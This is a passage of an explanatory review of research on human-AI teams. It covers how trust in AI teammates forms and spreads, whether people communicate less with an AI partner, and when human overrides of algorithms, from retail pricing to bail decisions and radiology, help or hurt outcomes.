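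People's scores did not differ significantly between the two bots. Yet they preferred the rule-based bot, trusted it more, understood it better and thought it was the better player. Some preferred it despite their own results. The table shows everyone who scored 24 in a game with the learned bot, along with the player with the highest combined total. Each figure is the sum of three games, so the maximum is 75.

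| Player | Points with learned bot | Points with rule-based bot | Preference for rule-based bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 57 | 28 | Strongest possible |
| 19 | 68 | 48 | Strongest possible |
| 20 | 70 | 35 | Strongest possible |
| 2 (highest total) | 68 | 54 | One step below the strongest |

Player 20 scored twice as many points with the learned bot and still wanted the other one as a partner.

The problem was how the learned bot played. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, strange or seemingly illogical moves did the most to break trust. "I gave him information and he just throws it away," one participant complained. Some bots of this type use a colour hint to tell their partner to discard a particular card, a convention that no human would guess. Some players said the learned bot took little mental effort to play with, often because they had given up on coordinating with it.

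The 19 players who considered themselves experts rated the learned bot much lower than the 10 novices did, while both groups rated the rule-based bot about the same. Experts rely on recognising familiar situations, and that knowledge is less useful with a partner who ignores the usual conventions. They had high standards for how a teammate should play, which is different from expecting a machine never to fail. A senior developer may likewise distrust an AI assistant whose code passes every test but is organised in a way no colleague would choose.

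A larger study of the same game suggests that learned AI is not itself the problem. Siu, Peña and colleagues (*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, 2025) had 241 people each play with two of eight bots. Three versions of a learned bot whose training discourages private conventions received some of the highest ratings. People's scores with a bot correlated only weakly with their ratings of it as a teammate (0.20, excluding a bot that moved at random), so differences in score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings.

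Participants reacted badly to plainly irrational moves. They could press a button whenever their partner's last move seemed questionable. Of the presses that followed a bot playing a card, 43% were for cards that the bot's information showed to be unplayable. Bots that more often discarded cards their information showed to be playable also had lower ratings, and the researchers estimate that one more such discard per 100 moves would lower a bot's rating by 9 points on a 35-point scale. The estimate goes beyond their data, since no bot except the random one made this mistake in more than about 0.5% of moves. It still suggests that people remember a few senseless moves better than many sensible ones.

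The third claim in the account under test is about a visible error. In Hanabi, players lost trust in the AI when its moves looked like errors, whether or not the team lost points as a result. A worker who can't see why an AI acted as it did can therefore lose trust in it even when it has done nothing wrong.

### How trust spreads through a team

A worker may also form an opinion of an AI without watching it work. *TIP* (2023), a model of trust in teams of several people and robots, draws on the reputation systems of online marketplaces, where buyers judge an unfamiliar seller by other people's experience. In the beta model, a colleague's report about the AI adds to *a* or *b* before the worker has given it a task.

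Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams*, interviewed 36 people who had each worked in a three-member team where a human or AI teammate spread trust or distrust of an AI. The interviews indicate that these opinions spread more readily when they come from a trustworthy teammate, through both social processes and people's own reasoning. Interviews can show why people changed their minds, but they can't measure how much their trust changed.

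*You, Me, and the AI* (2025) reports an online experiment and a second study in which participants' decisions affected their pay. In both, people's trust in an AI teammate closely followed their human teammate's trust in it, but this link disappeared when they considered the human untrustworthy. A respected engineer who calls a new AI assistant useless may therefore reduce colleagues' trust in it more than its first mistake would, while the same remark from someone they distrust may have no effect.

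Distrust of an AI teammate seems to spread more easily than trust, both within a team and from one team to another. This happened in a laboratory experiment by Duan and others, in which 40 people flew simulated reconnaissance missions in pairs of linked teams, each team made up of two humans and an AI. Within a team, people judged the AI mainly by working with it. Members of the other team had less experience of their own to weigh against what they heard, and negative word of mouth swayed them more easily. The beta model similarly gives more weight to failures, but in this experiment the people who lost trust had not necessarily seen the AI fail.

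A worker's trust in one AI agent can also affect their trust in others. Chung and Yang (2026), in *System-Wide Trust (SWT) Versus Component-Specific Trust (CST)*, studied people who worked with several AI agents at once. Some showed assimilation, in which trust in the other agents rises or falls along with trust in one. Fewer showed contrast, in which a bad agent makes a good one look better. People varied widely, so one agent's error could lower a worker's trust in all of them or in that agent alone.

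Teammates can come to trust their AI to different degrees even if they talk about it a lot. In *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, Renata and Lee simulated teams whose members took turns using an automated system and talked about it. Members' trust often diverged over time, as it did in data from real people, and small early differences could lead to very different outcomes. For example, two developers who share an assistant might come to opposite views of it because only one of them was on duty when it made its first bad fix. Renata and Lee note that the studies behind the expectation that talking leads to agreement lasted only hours or days.

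## Do people communicate less when a teammate is an AI?

People usually tell a colleague something because they assume the colleague doesn't know it yet. A worker who believes that an AI already has all the information it needs would see no reason to tell it anything. This reasoning underlies the second claim in the account under test, that people communicate less with an AI because they expect it to be perfect. A lower message count would confirm this claim only if the missing messages contained something the AI needed and people left them out because they thought the AI could do without it.

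### Volunteering information and asking for it

Since 1997, Nancy Cooke and her colleagues have studied teams that fly a simulated reconnaissance drone. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes the three roles. The navigator plans the route and sets limits on speed and altitude, the pilot flies the drone, and the photographer operates the camera. They communicate by text chat during 40-minute missions. To get a good photograph, they have to exchange information in a particular order. The navigator tells the pilot about the next target, the pilot and the photographer agree on a speed and altitude that suit the camera, and the photographer tells the other two whether the picture is good enough.

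Researchers call volunteering information "pushing" and asking for it "pulling". A navigator who sends the altitude limit before the pilot needs it is pushing, and a pilot who has to ask for it is pulling. Pulling takes an extra message and some waiting, and it works only if the pilot knows something is missing. The developer never mentioned the billing module's unusual date format, and the coding assistant had no reason to ask about it.

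The US Air Force's research laboratory built an AI pilot for this simulator years before today's language models. The pilot was a model of human thinking with 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words, and it could handle misspelled messages. When its partners were simple computer programs, it scored 889, compared with an average of 767 for human pilots. Cooke and colleagues still expected it to do better on its own than as a team player, partly because they thought it would offer and ask for information at the wrong times.

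Demir and others reported in 2017 that teams with an AI pilot volunteered information ("pushing") and asked for it ("pulling") less than all-human teams. Pushing was more closely associated with good performance than pulling was, and researchers have since tried to train teams to push information and to build AI teammates that do so. The counts covered the whole team, so an AI that rarely volunteers anything lowers the total by itself. The AI's limited grasp of language also gave its teammates a good reason to write less. The lower counts therefore don't show that people withheld information because they thought the pilot was perfect.

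In later experiments with the simulator, a hidden person played the AI pilot and made mistakes on purpose, such as flying on before the photographer had taken the picture. Teams volunteered more information during these failures than in normal flight, and the best teams increased it the most. But Bhatti, Demir and colleagues compared pairs of teammates in *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate* and found that when conditions got worse, trust and the volunteering of information both rose between the humans but fell between human and AI.

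In this experiment, people's trust in the AI and the flow of information fell together, when the team was already in trouble. This doesn't fit the account being tested, in which people lose trust only after they have been communicating too little. A navigator who doubts that the pilot will understand a message may stop sending messages.

### Believing that a teammate is an AI

*The Impact of Perceived Autonomous Agents on Dynamic Team Behaviors* (Demir, McNeese and Cooke, 2018) isolated the effect of believing that a teammate is an AI. The researchers told some drone teams that their pilot was a synthetic agent and others that it was a human in another location. Teams that believed their pilot was human planned more and performed better. Among teams told that the pilot was synthetic, a lack of planning was associated with worse performance.

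This is some of the best support for the second claim, because merely believing that the pilot was synthetic made people more passive, but it doesn't show why. Demir and colleagues suspect that people thought too little of the pilot, since they recommend giving people experience with synthetic teammates to overcome their negative perceptions. Expecting perfection could produce the same behaviour, because a navigator may stop planning with a pilot who seems hopeless or one who seems to need no help. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to ask people before the first mission how well they expected the pilot to do, then check whether those with the highest expectations planned the least.

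In *What Happens When Humans Believe Their Teammate is an AI?*, Musick, O'Neill and colleagues (2021) also varied only what people believed about their teammates. They gave 46 all-human teams a simulated task and, in two of the conditions, led people to think that one or more of their teammates were AI. In interviews afterwards, people described their teamwork differently depending on whom they thought they had worked with. The interviews can show how the teamwork felt to people, but not how much information they held back.

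*Investigating the Effects of Perceived Teammate Artificiality on Human Performance and Cognition* reports that people who believed their third teammate was an AI did worse overall but significantly better on the hardest task. Their understanding of the task matched their teammates' as closely as in the other teams, but this belief changed how well people thought the team was thinking together.

### Flying with Alice

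*Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (Qin, Lee and Sajda, 2025) reports the experiment that seems to fit the account best. Teams of three had to steer a virtual spacecraft through a series of rings and back to Earth. One member controlled left-right movement, another up-down movement, and the third speed. Each saw a different part of the scene, and random turbulence forced them to correct course constantly.

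Each trial had 15 rings. The first five were 2.5 times as wide as the spacecraft, the next five twice as wide, and the last five 1.5 times as wide. A trial ended when the team hit a ring, missed one or ran out of time. The teams flew in three sessions at least a day apart. In some trials they had to stay silent, in others they could use only command words such as "faster" or "left", and in the rest they could talk freely.

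Ten of the teams had three people. In the other 12, two people flew with "Alice", who always controlled the speed. A video introduced Alice as a state-of-the-art AI that could talk and work with them in real time. Alice was really an experimenter who knew the task well and spoke through a voice changer.

The teams with Alice passed fewer rings, even though an expert had replaced a beginner. They also talked less often and for less time, and the two participants pressed their controls more. The table gives the results over all trials. *F* compares the gap between the two kinds of team with the variation among teams of the same kind, and *P* is the probability of a gap at least this large if the kind of team made no difference. The last column is calculated from the *F* values.

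| | Teams with Alice | *F*(1, 20) | *P* | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rings passed | Fewer | 23.28 | 0.0001 | 2.1 |
| How often the team spoke | Less | 4.45 | 0.048 | 0.9 |
| How long the team spoke | Less | 7.06 | 0.015 | 1.1 |
| Presses, left-right pilot | More | 44.33 | < 0.0001 | 2.9 |
| Presses, up-down pilot | More | 36.42 | < 0.0001 | 2.6 |
| Presses, speed pilot | About the same | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.1 |

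The difference in how much the teams talked is the smallest of the significant differences, and Alice accounts for some of it. The team totals include the speed pilot, who was a participant in the all-human teams and the experimenter in the teams with Alice. Qin and colleagues also analyzed each role separately, and only the speed pilot spoke significantly less often in the teams with Alice (*P* = 0.046). Among the participants, left-right pilots spoke for significantly less time (*P* = 0.03). Up-down pilots also spoke less, but that difference could have been due to chance. People probably did talk less with Alice, but the evidence for this is weaker than the team totals suggest.

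### Did less talk lower the scores?

The teams with Alice scored lower than the other teams even when nobody could talk. The gap was just as clear in these silent trials (*P* = 0.0016) as in those with command words (*P* = 0.0024) or free speech (*P* = 0.0013), and neither kind of team scored significantly better when its members could talk. Talking less therefore can't be the whole cause of the lower scores, and it may not have been a cause at all. It could still have had an indirect effect, because the rules on talking changed every five trials and teams may have used in the silent trials what they had worked out earlier by talking.

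People also did not seem to think Alice was perfect. After the first session, they rated Alice as less helpful (*P* = 0.038) and less of a leader (*P* = 0.0085) than participants in the all-human teams rated the human in the same role. But they gave these ratings after a whole session, so they could have started with high hopes and lost them. Trust in Alice then rose from each session to the next (*P* = 0.0007 overall), and by the third session Alice's ratings were about the same as a human's.

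A lack of trust is also a poor explanation for the gap in scores between the two kinds of team. The gap was not statistically significant in the first session (*P* = 0.11), when people thought least of Alice, but it was significant in the second (*P* = 0.003) and third (*P* = 0.001), as trust was rising.

Qin and colleagues put more weight on the extra presses, suggesting that people were trying to make up for shortcomings they saw in Alice and that this upset the team's coordination. People who flew with Alice also had wider pupils and blinked more, which the researchers interpret as signs of higher arousal, along with lower engagement or greater mental effort.

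The extra presses weren't overrides, because participants pressed their own controls and couldn't take over the speed from Alice. The craft's speed may be a simpler explanation. An expert might have flown at a different speed from a beginner, and the other two pilots would have to steer more often in a faster craft. Alice pressed the controls about as often as a human speed pilot, but the number of presses doesn't show how fast the craft was going.

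The two kinds of team differed in other ways besides what people believed about the third member. Alice used a keyboard and an ordinary monitor, while the human speed pilots wore virtual reality headsets. The researchers also ran all the human teams first and the teams with Alice afterwards, instead of assigning people at random. They recruited 23 all-human teams but analysed only 10, because some did not finish all three sessions and others had technical problems. They kept 12 of the 13 pairs recruited to fly with Alice. If the all-human teams that finished were unusually keen or well organised, they might have done better with any teammate.

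The gap was statistically significant for the medium rings (*P* = 0.027) and, narrowly, for the smallest (*P* = 0.049), but not for the widest (*P* = 0.44). Qin and colleagues conclude that an AI teammate does more harm as a task gets harder, the opposite of the result for the hardest task in *Investigating the Effects of Perceived Teammate Artificiality on Human Performance and Cognition*. The scoring may be part of the reason, since a team that failed at a medium ring never reached the smallest ones in that trial. The published statistics are also hard to reconcile, because the overall gap is larger than the gaps at the three levels can explain unless teams that did well at one level tended to do badly at another. With only 22 teams, the experiment is better evidence that something went wrong with Alice than evidence of the cause.

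### More messages to an AI partner

People communicated more with an AI than with a human in a much larger experiment. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) gave 2,234 people in the United States 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. They randomly assigned 976 people to work in pairs and 1,258 to work with an AI agent that ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Partners shared a workspace where both could chat, edit the text, and choose or generate images. The agent could do everything a person could except submit an advertisement.

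People with an AI partner sent 56% more messages than people with a human partner, or about 13 more each. The share of messages about the task was 9 percentage points higher, with more suggestions, instructions and planning, while the share of social and emotional messages was 11 points lower. Because the total was so much higher, people probably sent the AI at least as many social messages as they would have sent a human, along with many more about the work.

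People working with an AI also did less of the writing themselves. They made 73% fewer text edits than people in human pairs and left about 58% of the writing to the AI, whereas each person in a human pair did half on average, by definition. This explains many of the extra messages, because a person who wants a different headline can type it or ask the AI for it, and only asking adds to the message count.

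Ju and Aral did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI until the task was over, but most worked it out. When asked, 94.5% of those with an AI partner thought it was an AI, counting those who chose the middle of the scale. Among those with a human partner, 57.4% thought it was a human, so more than four in ten at least suspected an AI.

These mistaken beliefs provide a rough check of whether just believing a teammate is an AI makes people write less. The table compares each group with the people who mistook a human for an AI, after adjusting for age and gender.

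| | Thought partner was human | Thought partner was AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Human partner** | 4.7 more messages | Baseline |
| **AI partner** | 2.4 more messages | 18.6 more messages |

People with a human partner wrote about five fewer messages if they suspected their partner was an AI, which fits the second claim and the drone teams' reduced planning. But people with an AI partner wrote about 16 more messages if they recognised that it was an AI. So believing that a partner is an AI doesn't always have the same effect on how much people write.

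Neither comparison shows cause and effect, because people formed their beliefs about their partner during the task. Someone whose partner wrote little may have decided it was a machine, and someone who wrote a lot to the AI had more chances to notice what it was. Also, fewer than 70 people failed to recognise the AI. Ju and Aral point out that people who are comfortable with AI may both recognise it more easily and work with it more efficiently. They propose an experiment that tells only some participants that their partner is an AI.

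### Does the AI need to know?

Members of the drone teams depended on each other for information more than members of the advertising teams did. In the drone simulator, the navigator, pilot and photographer each have information that the others need, so failing to send a message can ruin a photograph. In the advertising task, the agent received the same instructions as the human, along with the current text, a screenshot of the image, the earlier advertisements and the whole chat. The human's preferences were almost the only thing it couldn't see. People sent it plenty of instructions, but they had little important information that they could forget to share.

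Many workplaces are more like the drone simulator in this respect. A developer can send a coding assistant 50 detailed instructions and still not mention the unusual date format. Someone counting the messages would think the two communicated closely, even though the developer left out the one fact that mattered. Ju and Aral's results are strong evidence against the idea that people are generally reluctant to talk to AI, but they provide little evidence about whether people volunteer what only they know.

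Correlations in Ju and Aral's study suggest that a drop in friendly conversation with an AI may not hurt the team. In human pairs, people whose share of social messages was ten percentage points higher made about 0.4 more advertisements each. With an AI partner, this link nearly disappeared, and a larger share of social messages was associated with lower-rated text and images. People who wrote mainly about the task got better ratings when working with an AI but worse ratings when working with a human.

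Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the effect of conversation directly by having 68 people make burgers with an AI agent in a game based on *Overcooked*. The two cooks shared a ring-shaped kitchen with narrow aisles, where they could easily get in each other's way or prepare the same order twice. Depending on the group, both cooks, only one of them or neither could send messages. People sent messages by clicking buttons, such as one for "We need lettuce", while the agent wrote its own short sentences.

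Teams scored lowest when both sides could send messages. Most participants said that communicating added to their burden, and they tended to overlook messages while they were busy cooking. They judged what the agent was doing mainly by watching it. Since both cooks could see the whole kitchen, a message often added little and took time away from cooking. But groups with one-way messages did not score lower, so the trouble seems to have come from having to send and read messages at the same time.

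The agent also had a module for theory of mind, the ability to infer what someone else wants or intends. Zhang and colleagues switched it on for some games and off for others. It didn't significantly improve the scores, but people understood the agent better and felt that it understood them, mostly because of how it adjusted its movements to theirs. Counts of messages leave out this kind of communication, such as a cook stepping aside at the right moment.

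The agent used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024 that was too slow to choose every move during play, so the agent followed preset rules that the model adjusted. A faster agent might make conversation more useful, but players would still lose time clicking a button when they had urgent tasks, such as dealing with burning beef.

### Asking the AI instead of a colleague

AI may also reduce how much people talk to one another. In October 2026, Kate Niederhoffer, Jeffrey Hancock and others published a survey in *Harvard Business Review* under the title "Team Dynamics Weaken When Employees Turn to AI Instead of Colleagues". BetterUp Labs, the research arm of a coaching company, had carried it out with the Stanford Social Media Lab among just over 1,000 full-time desk workers in the United States. SmarterArticles' *AI at Work* (2026) gives the main figures:

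| | Share of workers |
|---|---|
| AI replaces a teammate for quick information | 83% |
| AI replaces a teammate for a routine conversation or check-in | 37% |
| They habitually go to AI instead of colleagues | 20% |
| Teammates come to them less often because they go to AI first | 49% |

These workers ask the AI the questions they used to ask a colleague, much like the students described earlier who relied on AI because it was socially easier to approach. The researchers suggest that people may avoid colleagues because they fear being judged or don't want to impose, and that they can get help from AI without either worry.

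The more people turned to AI instead of a teammate, the less teammates seemed to trust one another and the worse they coordinated. *AI can weaken relationships between people* (Werdmuller, 2026) puts the difference at 20% or more. Asking a colleague a quick question can build trust or bring up something the person didn't know to ask about. For example, a developer who asks about the billing module might also hear about the date format, but an AI assistant can't pass on information it hasn't been given.

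The survey doesn't show that using AI caused the loss of trust. People who already distrust their colleagues, or whose team is badly organised, have good reason to ask an AI instead. Remote workers might ask an AI because nobody is around to answer, and distance could also weaken trust. The 49% who said teammates come to them less were also explaining other people's behaviour, and they may have blamed AI for questions that stopped for some other reason.

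## When do people override an AI that was right?

The last claim in the account under test is that workers take over work an AI was doing correctly. Checking this requires knowing what the AI's choice would have led to, and an override usually makes that impossible to find out. If a manager rejects an algorithm's price of €80 for a coat and sells it at €60, the company learns how many people buy it at €60 but not how many would have bought it at €80. Even if the coat sells well, the override may have lost the company money.

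Laboratory researchers know when the AI was right because they choose tasks with known answers, but few workplaces have known answers to check against. The best method outside the laboratory is to choose at random which overrides take effect. If a company carries out its managers' overrides in a random set of stores and ignores them in the rest, the difference in profit shows what the overrides were worth on average, but not which ones were unnecessary.

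People sometimes override an AI pre-emptively, before it has made any visible error in the case at hand, as when a shop's buyer rejects a recommendation without trying it. At other times they override it after seeing an error, as when a developer rewrites a fix that has just failed a test. The account predicts that needless overrides become more common after the first visible error. But an error in one case can also lead someone to override pre-emptively in the next, so a count of overrides is of little use without a record of the errors each person had already seen.

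### Choosing the right cases

Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 cases right and a person working alone gets 80. If the person takes over 20 of the cases, gets 16 of them right, and leaves the rest to the AI, the number the team gets right depends on which 20 the person took.

| | 20 cases at random | 20 cases that include most AI errors |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors among the 20 | 2 | 8 |
| AI right on the other 80 | 72 | 78 |
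| Person right on the 20 | 16 | 16 |
| **Team total** | **88** | **94** |
| Overrides where the AI was right | 18 | 12 |

In the last column, the team beats the AI alone even though 12 of the 20 overrides were unnecessary. More would have been unnecessary if the person had got some of the AI's eight errors wrong too, since replacing one wrong answer with another achieves nothing. The team would match the AI's 90 if the 20 cases included four of its errors, because the AI and the person would then each get 16 of them right. Twenty cases chosen at random would include two errors on average, so this person has to be more than twice as good as chance at spotting errors for overriding to improve on the AI's score.

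Someone who takes over a case from an AI that was right may still reach the same answer and lose only time. When there are just two options, as in the used-car experiment, overriding a correct AI means choosing the wrong one. Participants in that experiment made the right decision about 64% of the time, less often than the AI alone.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate how often people follow an AI from how well they choose when to follow it. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from their own. They then calculate four average scores:

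- *R*₀ is the score of the AI alone or the person alone, whichever is higher.
- *R* is the score of an ideal decision-maker who always picks the answer more likely to be right.
- *R*ₘ is the score of an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person does.
- *B* is the real person's score.

The loss from following the AI too much or too little is (*R* − *R*ₘ) / (*R* − *R*₀). The loss from picking the wrong cases, called discrimination loss, is (*R*ₘ − *B*) / (*R* − *R*₀). In the worked example, the person overrides 20 cases either way, so the gap between 88 and 94 comes entirely from which cases they choose, and telling them to trust the AI more would not address that.

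Guo and colleagues also object to treating every rejection of a correct AI answer as an equally serious mistake. If the person was almost as likely to be right as the AI, rejecting its answer was a reasonable decision that turned out badly.

People can be worse than random at choosing when to override an AI. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises work by Sele and Chugunova, who found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

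### Car parts and fashion discounts

Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha used random assignment to test overrides at an American retailer of replacement car parts. Customers who need a part to get their car running won't wait for the shop to order it, but most parts sit on the shelf for about a year before selling. The retailer had a tool that forecast demand for each part at each store from local car registrations, the weather and past sales, then flagged poor sellers for removal. The company's buyers rejected more than half of the tool's recommendations and kept the parts.

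For 12 months, the retailer followed the buyers' overrides for more than 30,000 products in some stores and ignored them in others. According to *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall but increased it for products in their growth stage, which were new to the market. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* puts that increase at more than 23%. The overall effect was negative because the vast majority of products were older.

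New parts have little sales history for an algorithm to learn from, but manufacturers see early which ones are selling, because dealers usually repair the cars that are still under warranty and get the parts directly from them. Kesavan and Kushwaha learned in interviews that buyers and suppliers talk about this all the time. The buyers therefore knew something useful about new parts, but they also overrode the tool on thousands of older parts, for which the tool had better information than they did.

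At Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, an algorithm sets a default discount of up to 70% for each product in each country. Managers responsible for a category, such as men's outdoor sportswear, can then lower the price further. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which Zalando blocked these overrides for randomly chosen groups of products. The first covered only overrides that the company's own forecast ranked in the bottom half, and the managers who proposed them didn't know about the experiment. The second covered overrides across the whole ranking. The table shows how blocking the overrides affected products that managers had wanted to discount further.

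| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Products in the experiment | 32,897 in 12 countries | About 650,000 in 8 countries |
| Length | 15 days | 13 days |
| Price | +30% | +14% |
| Units sold | −65% | −39% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Profit | +237% | No significant change |

The 237% looks more dramatic than it is because the overridden products had been earning so little. With the overrides in place, one half of the sample would have made a loss on average. Two weeks is also a short time to judge a discount, since managers sometimes cut prices to clear excess stock, and the cost of keeping that stock may only show up later.

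The average result of the second experiment combined two opposite effects. Huelden and colleagues ranked the overrides by comparing the expected profit margin at the manager's price with the margin at the algorithm's price. Blocking the better half of the overrides lowered profit, while blocking the worse half raised it, although that increase could have been due to chance. Zalando could therefore use figures it already had to predict, to some extent, which overrides would do harm.

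Managers set one discount for all countries, while the algorithm priced each country separately. When managers discounted a coat because it was selling badly in some countries, they also cut its price where it was selling well. But managers often noticed new fashions before they showed up in the data. The algorithm's designers had also set safety limits on how far it could change a price in a week, and managers could exceed them. Some good overrides may have corrected the designers' caution more than any error in the algorithm's forecasts.

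### Judges and bail

Many courts assign judges to cases more or less by chance. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) used this to study 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges decided whether to release each defendant before trial. By law, they could consider only the risk that the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. An algorithm scored this risk using facts such as age and criminal record, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release defendants and 54% of its recommendations to detain them, or 18% overall.

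A judge who often overrides the algorithm may just be more lenient than its designers, which is a difference in policy, not a mistake. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the 80% with the lowest risk scores had been released instead. The judge had detained some of those people, so nobody could observe how they would have behaved. But other judges saw similar defendants and released nearly all the low-scoring ones. The researchers plotted misconduct against release rates across judges and extended the line to the point where a judge would release everyone below a given score.

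By this estimate, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Of all the judges, 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. Overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

These shares are uncertain. The standard error of the 69% figure is 14 percentage points, so the true share could be below half. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, also warns that 62 judges is a small sample. But judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too, which suggests real differences in skill.

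The better judges differed from the others in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. They did not override the algorithm less often, and the defendants in the cases where they overrode it looked much the same on paper. The weaker judges gave too much weight to things like an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to aggravating factors noted in the file, which predicted a lot. In a survey, the weaker judges also considered demographic factors such as race more important than the better judges did, while the better judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and money. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges, but years of experience made no significant difference.

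The weaker judges also overreacted to shocking cases. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk people, with no detectable effect on misconduct. This resembles the account's prediction that people override needlessly after an error. But the earlier release wasn't necessarily the algorithm's error, since a judge may have released that defendant against its recommendation.

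### Amazon's warehouse managers

In July 2026, Business Insider reported that managers at Amazon were bypassing software that calculates how many people each warehouse area needs and recommends moving workers between areas. According to IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of the report, some managers ignored the recommendations and asked engineers to turn the controls off. Shortly after Amazon first tried to make the software's decisions binding, one manager asked for it to be shut off at once and promised to explain later. A product manager suspended enforcement within minutes.

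Some managers were reacting to problems they had seen. One complained that automatic staffing changes kept parcels circulating through the building instead of going through the first time. Others thought the software lacked information they had on the warehouse floor. They said it overreacted to brief dips in the number of parcels and took people away from urgent work. One manager asked whether it accounted for the fact that a tall, heavily built man could catch up on a backlog much faster than a small woman of 67.

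BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* attributes the overrides to distrust of the algorithm. But some managers also wanted to keep extra workers to protect their own area's output, and they would have had that reason even if they thought the recommendations were best for the warehouse as a whole. Amazon's internal documents mention overstaffing and altered time records that hid working hours.

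Nobody has published evidence of whether the managers or the software made better decisions. According to one internal document, Amazon couldn't really measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its decisions. Enforcing them in a random selection of warehouses would be enough to measure it, as the car-parts retailer showed. In its documents, Amazon instead made enforcement the goal for 2026 and counted fewer overrides as a success, although having fewer would save money only if most overrides were unnecessary.

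An Amazon spokesperson rejected the report's premise. The company said it was testing the system in a small number of US warehouses, that managers still made the final staffing decisions, and that the messages came from a few managers during an early trial.

### Muting an AI teammate

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) followed 23 experienced quiz players in nine teams through 24 matches across two tournaments. Before each round, teams picked two AI teammates from a pool of 16. These agents were built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and their accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%. Players could silence an agent that kept getting things wrong.

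In one part of the game, a moderator read clues that gradually got easier, and any human or AI player could interrupt with an answer. A right answer earned ten points. A wrong one usually lost five points and shut the whole team out of the question. Between questions, a team could mute an AI for the rest of the game. In one match, the clues described a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, and an AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the AI.

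The AI's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether a team would mute it, so teams were mostly reacting to errors they had seen. Muting is also pre-emptive in a sense, because nobody knows how the AI would have answered the remaining questions. Muting in response to errors looks like the behaviour the account describes, but Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs on. The exception was a strong team that muted too much.

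About 73% of mutings came later than would have been ideal and 18% came too early, so the teams' timing doesn't suggest that people generally give up on an AI too quickly. The early mutings were bigger mistakes, coming almost ten questions too soon on average in a 20-question game. These estimates are rough, because after an AI interrupted with a wrong answer, nobody could know whether a human teammate would have got it right. The organisers also commissioned questions that exploited known weaknesses of AI, so muting was probably more useful than it would be in ordinary work.

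In another part of the game, the humans agreed on an answer, saw what their two AIs suggested, and then gave a final answer. Muted AIs still made suggestions, so a team that distrusted an AI's timing could still use its knowledge. Teams missed help more often than they followed bad advice. They failed to adopt an AI's right answer 3.9% of the time when their first answer was wrong, and switched to an AI's wrong answer 1.7% of the time when their first answer was right. Both mistakes were rare, and working together raised accuracy from 42.8% for first answers to 81.7% for final ones.

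A general distrust of AI doesn't explain the missed help very well. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the rate of missed help rose to 64.5%. In those cases, the team rejected a correct answer from one AI partly because another AI agreed with the team. Teams also got better at choosing between AIs that disagreed, picking the right one 27% of the time early on and 75% of the time later. They often found out quickly which answer was right, while bail judges and buyers of car parts seldom do.

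### Two readings of the same X-ray

A person can also partially override an AI by moving only some of the way towards its answer. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists estimate the probability of various diseases from chest X-rays. The radiologists saw some X-rays alone and others with an AI's estimates, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

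The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates didn't make them more accurate on average. Their estimates moved towards the AI's, and they became more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. Seeing the clinical history did improve their accuracy, so they had good reason not to rely on the AI alone.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this pattern to two mistakes by the radiologists. They gave the AI's estimates too little weight compared with their own information, an error the paper calls automation neglect. They also treated the AI's reading and their own as independent, although both were based largely on the same image.

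Suppose the odds of pneumonia are even before anyone looks at the X-ray, and a shadow on it leads both the doctor and the AI to put the odds at two to one. A doctor who treats the two readings as independent multiplies the odds and gets four to one, or 80%. But if both readings rest entirely on the same shadow, the AI's reading adds no evidence, and the odds should stay at two to one, or 67%.

Giving the AI too little weight can't by itself explain why its help did no good. Agarwal and colleagues show that doctors who made only that mistake would still benefit from seeing the AI's estimates, though less than they could. Doctors become less accurate only when they also count the same evidence twice. Telling them to trust the AI more would not correct this second mistake.

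### Why people step in

Private information best explains the overrides that help. Car-parts buyers knew what suppliers were selling, Zalando's managers knew what was coming into fashion, and the best judges knew which details in a file mattered. But weaker judges made worse decisions with the same files. People may override an algorithm because they have information it lacks, without knowing whether that information is useful.

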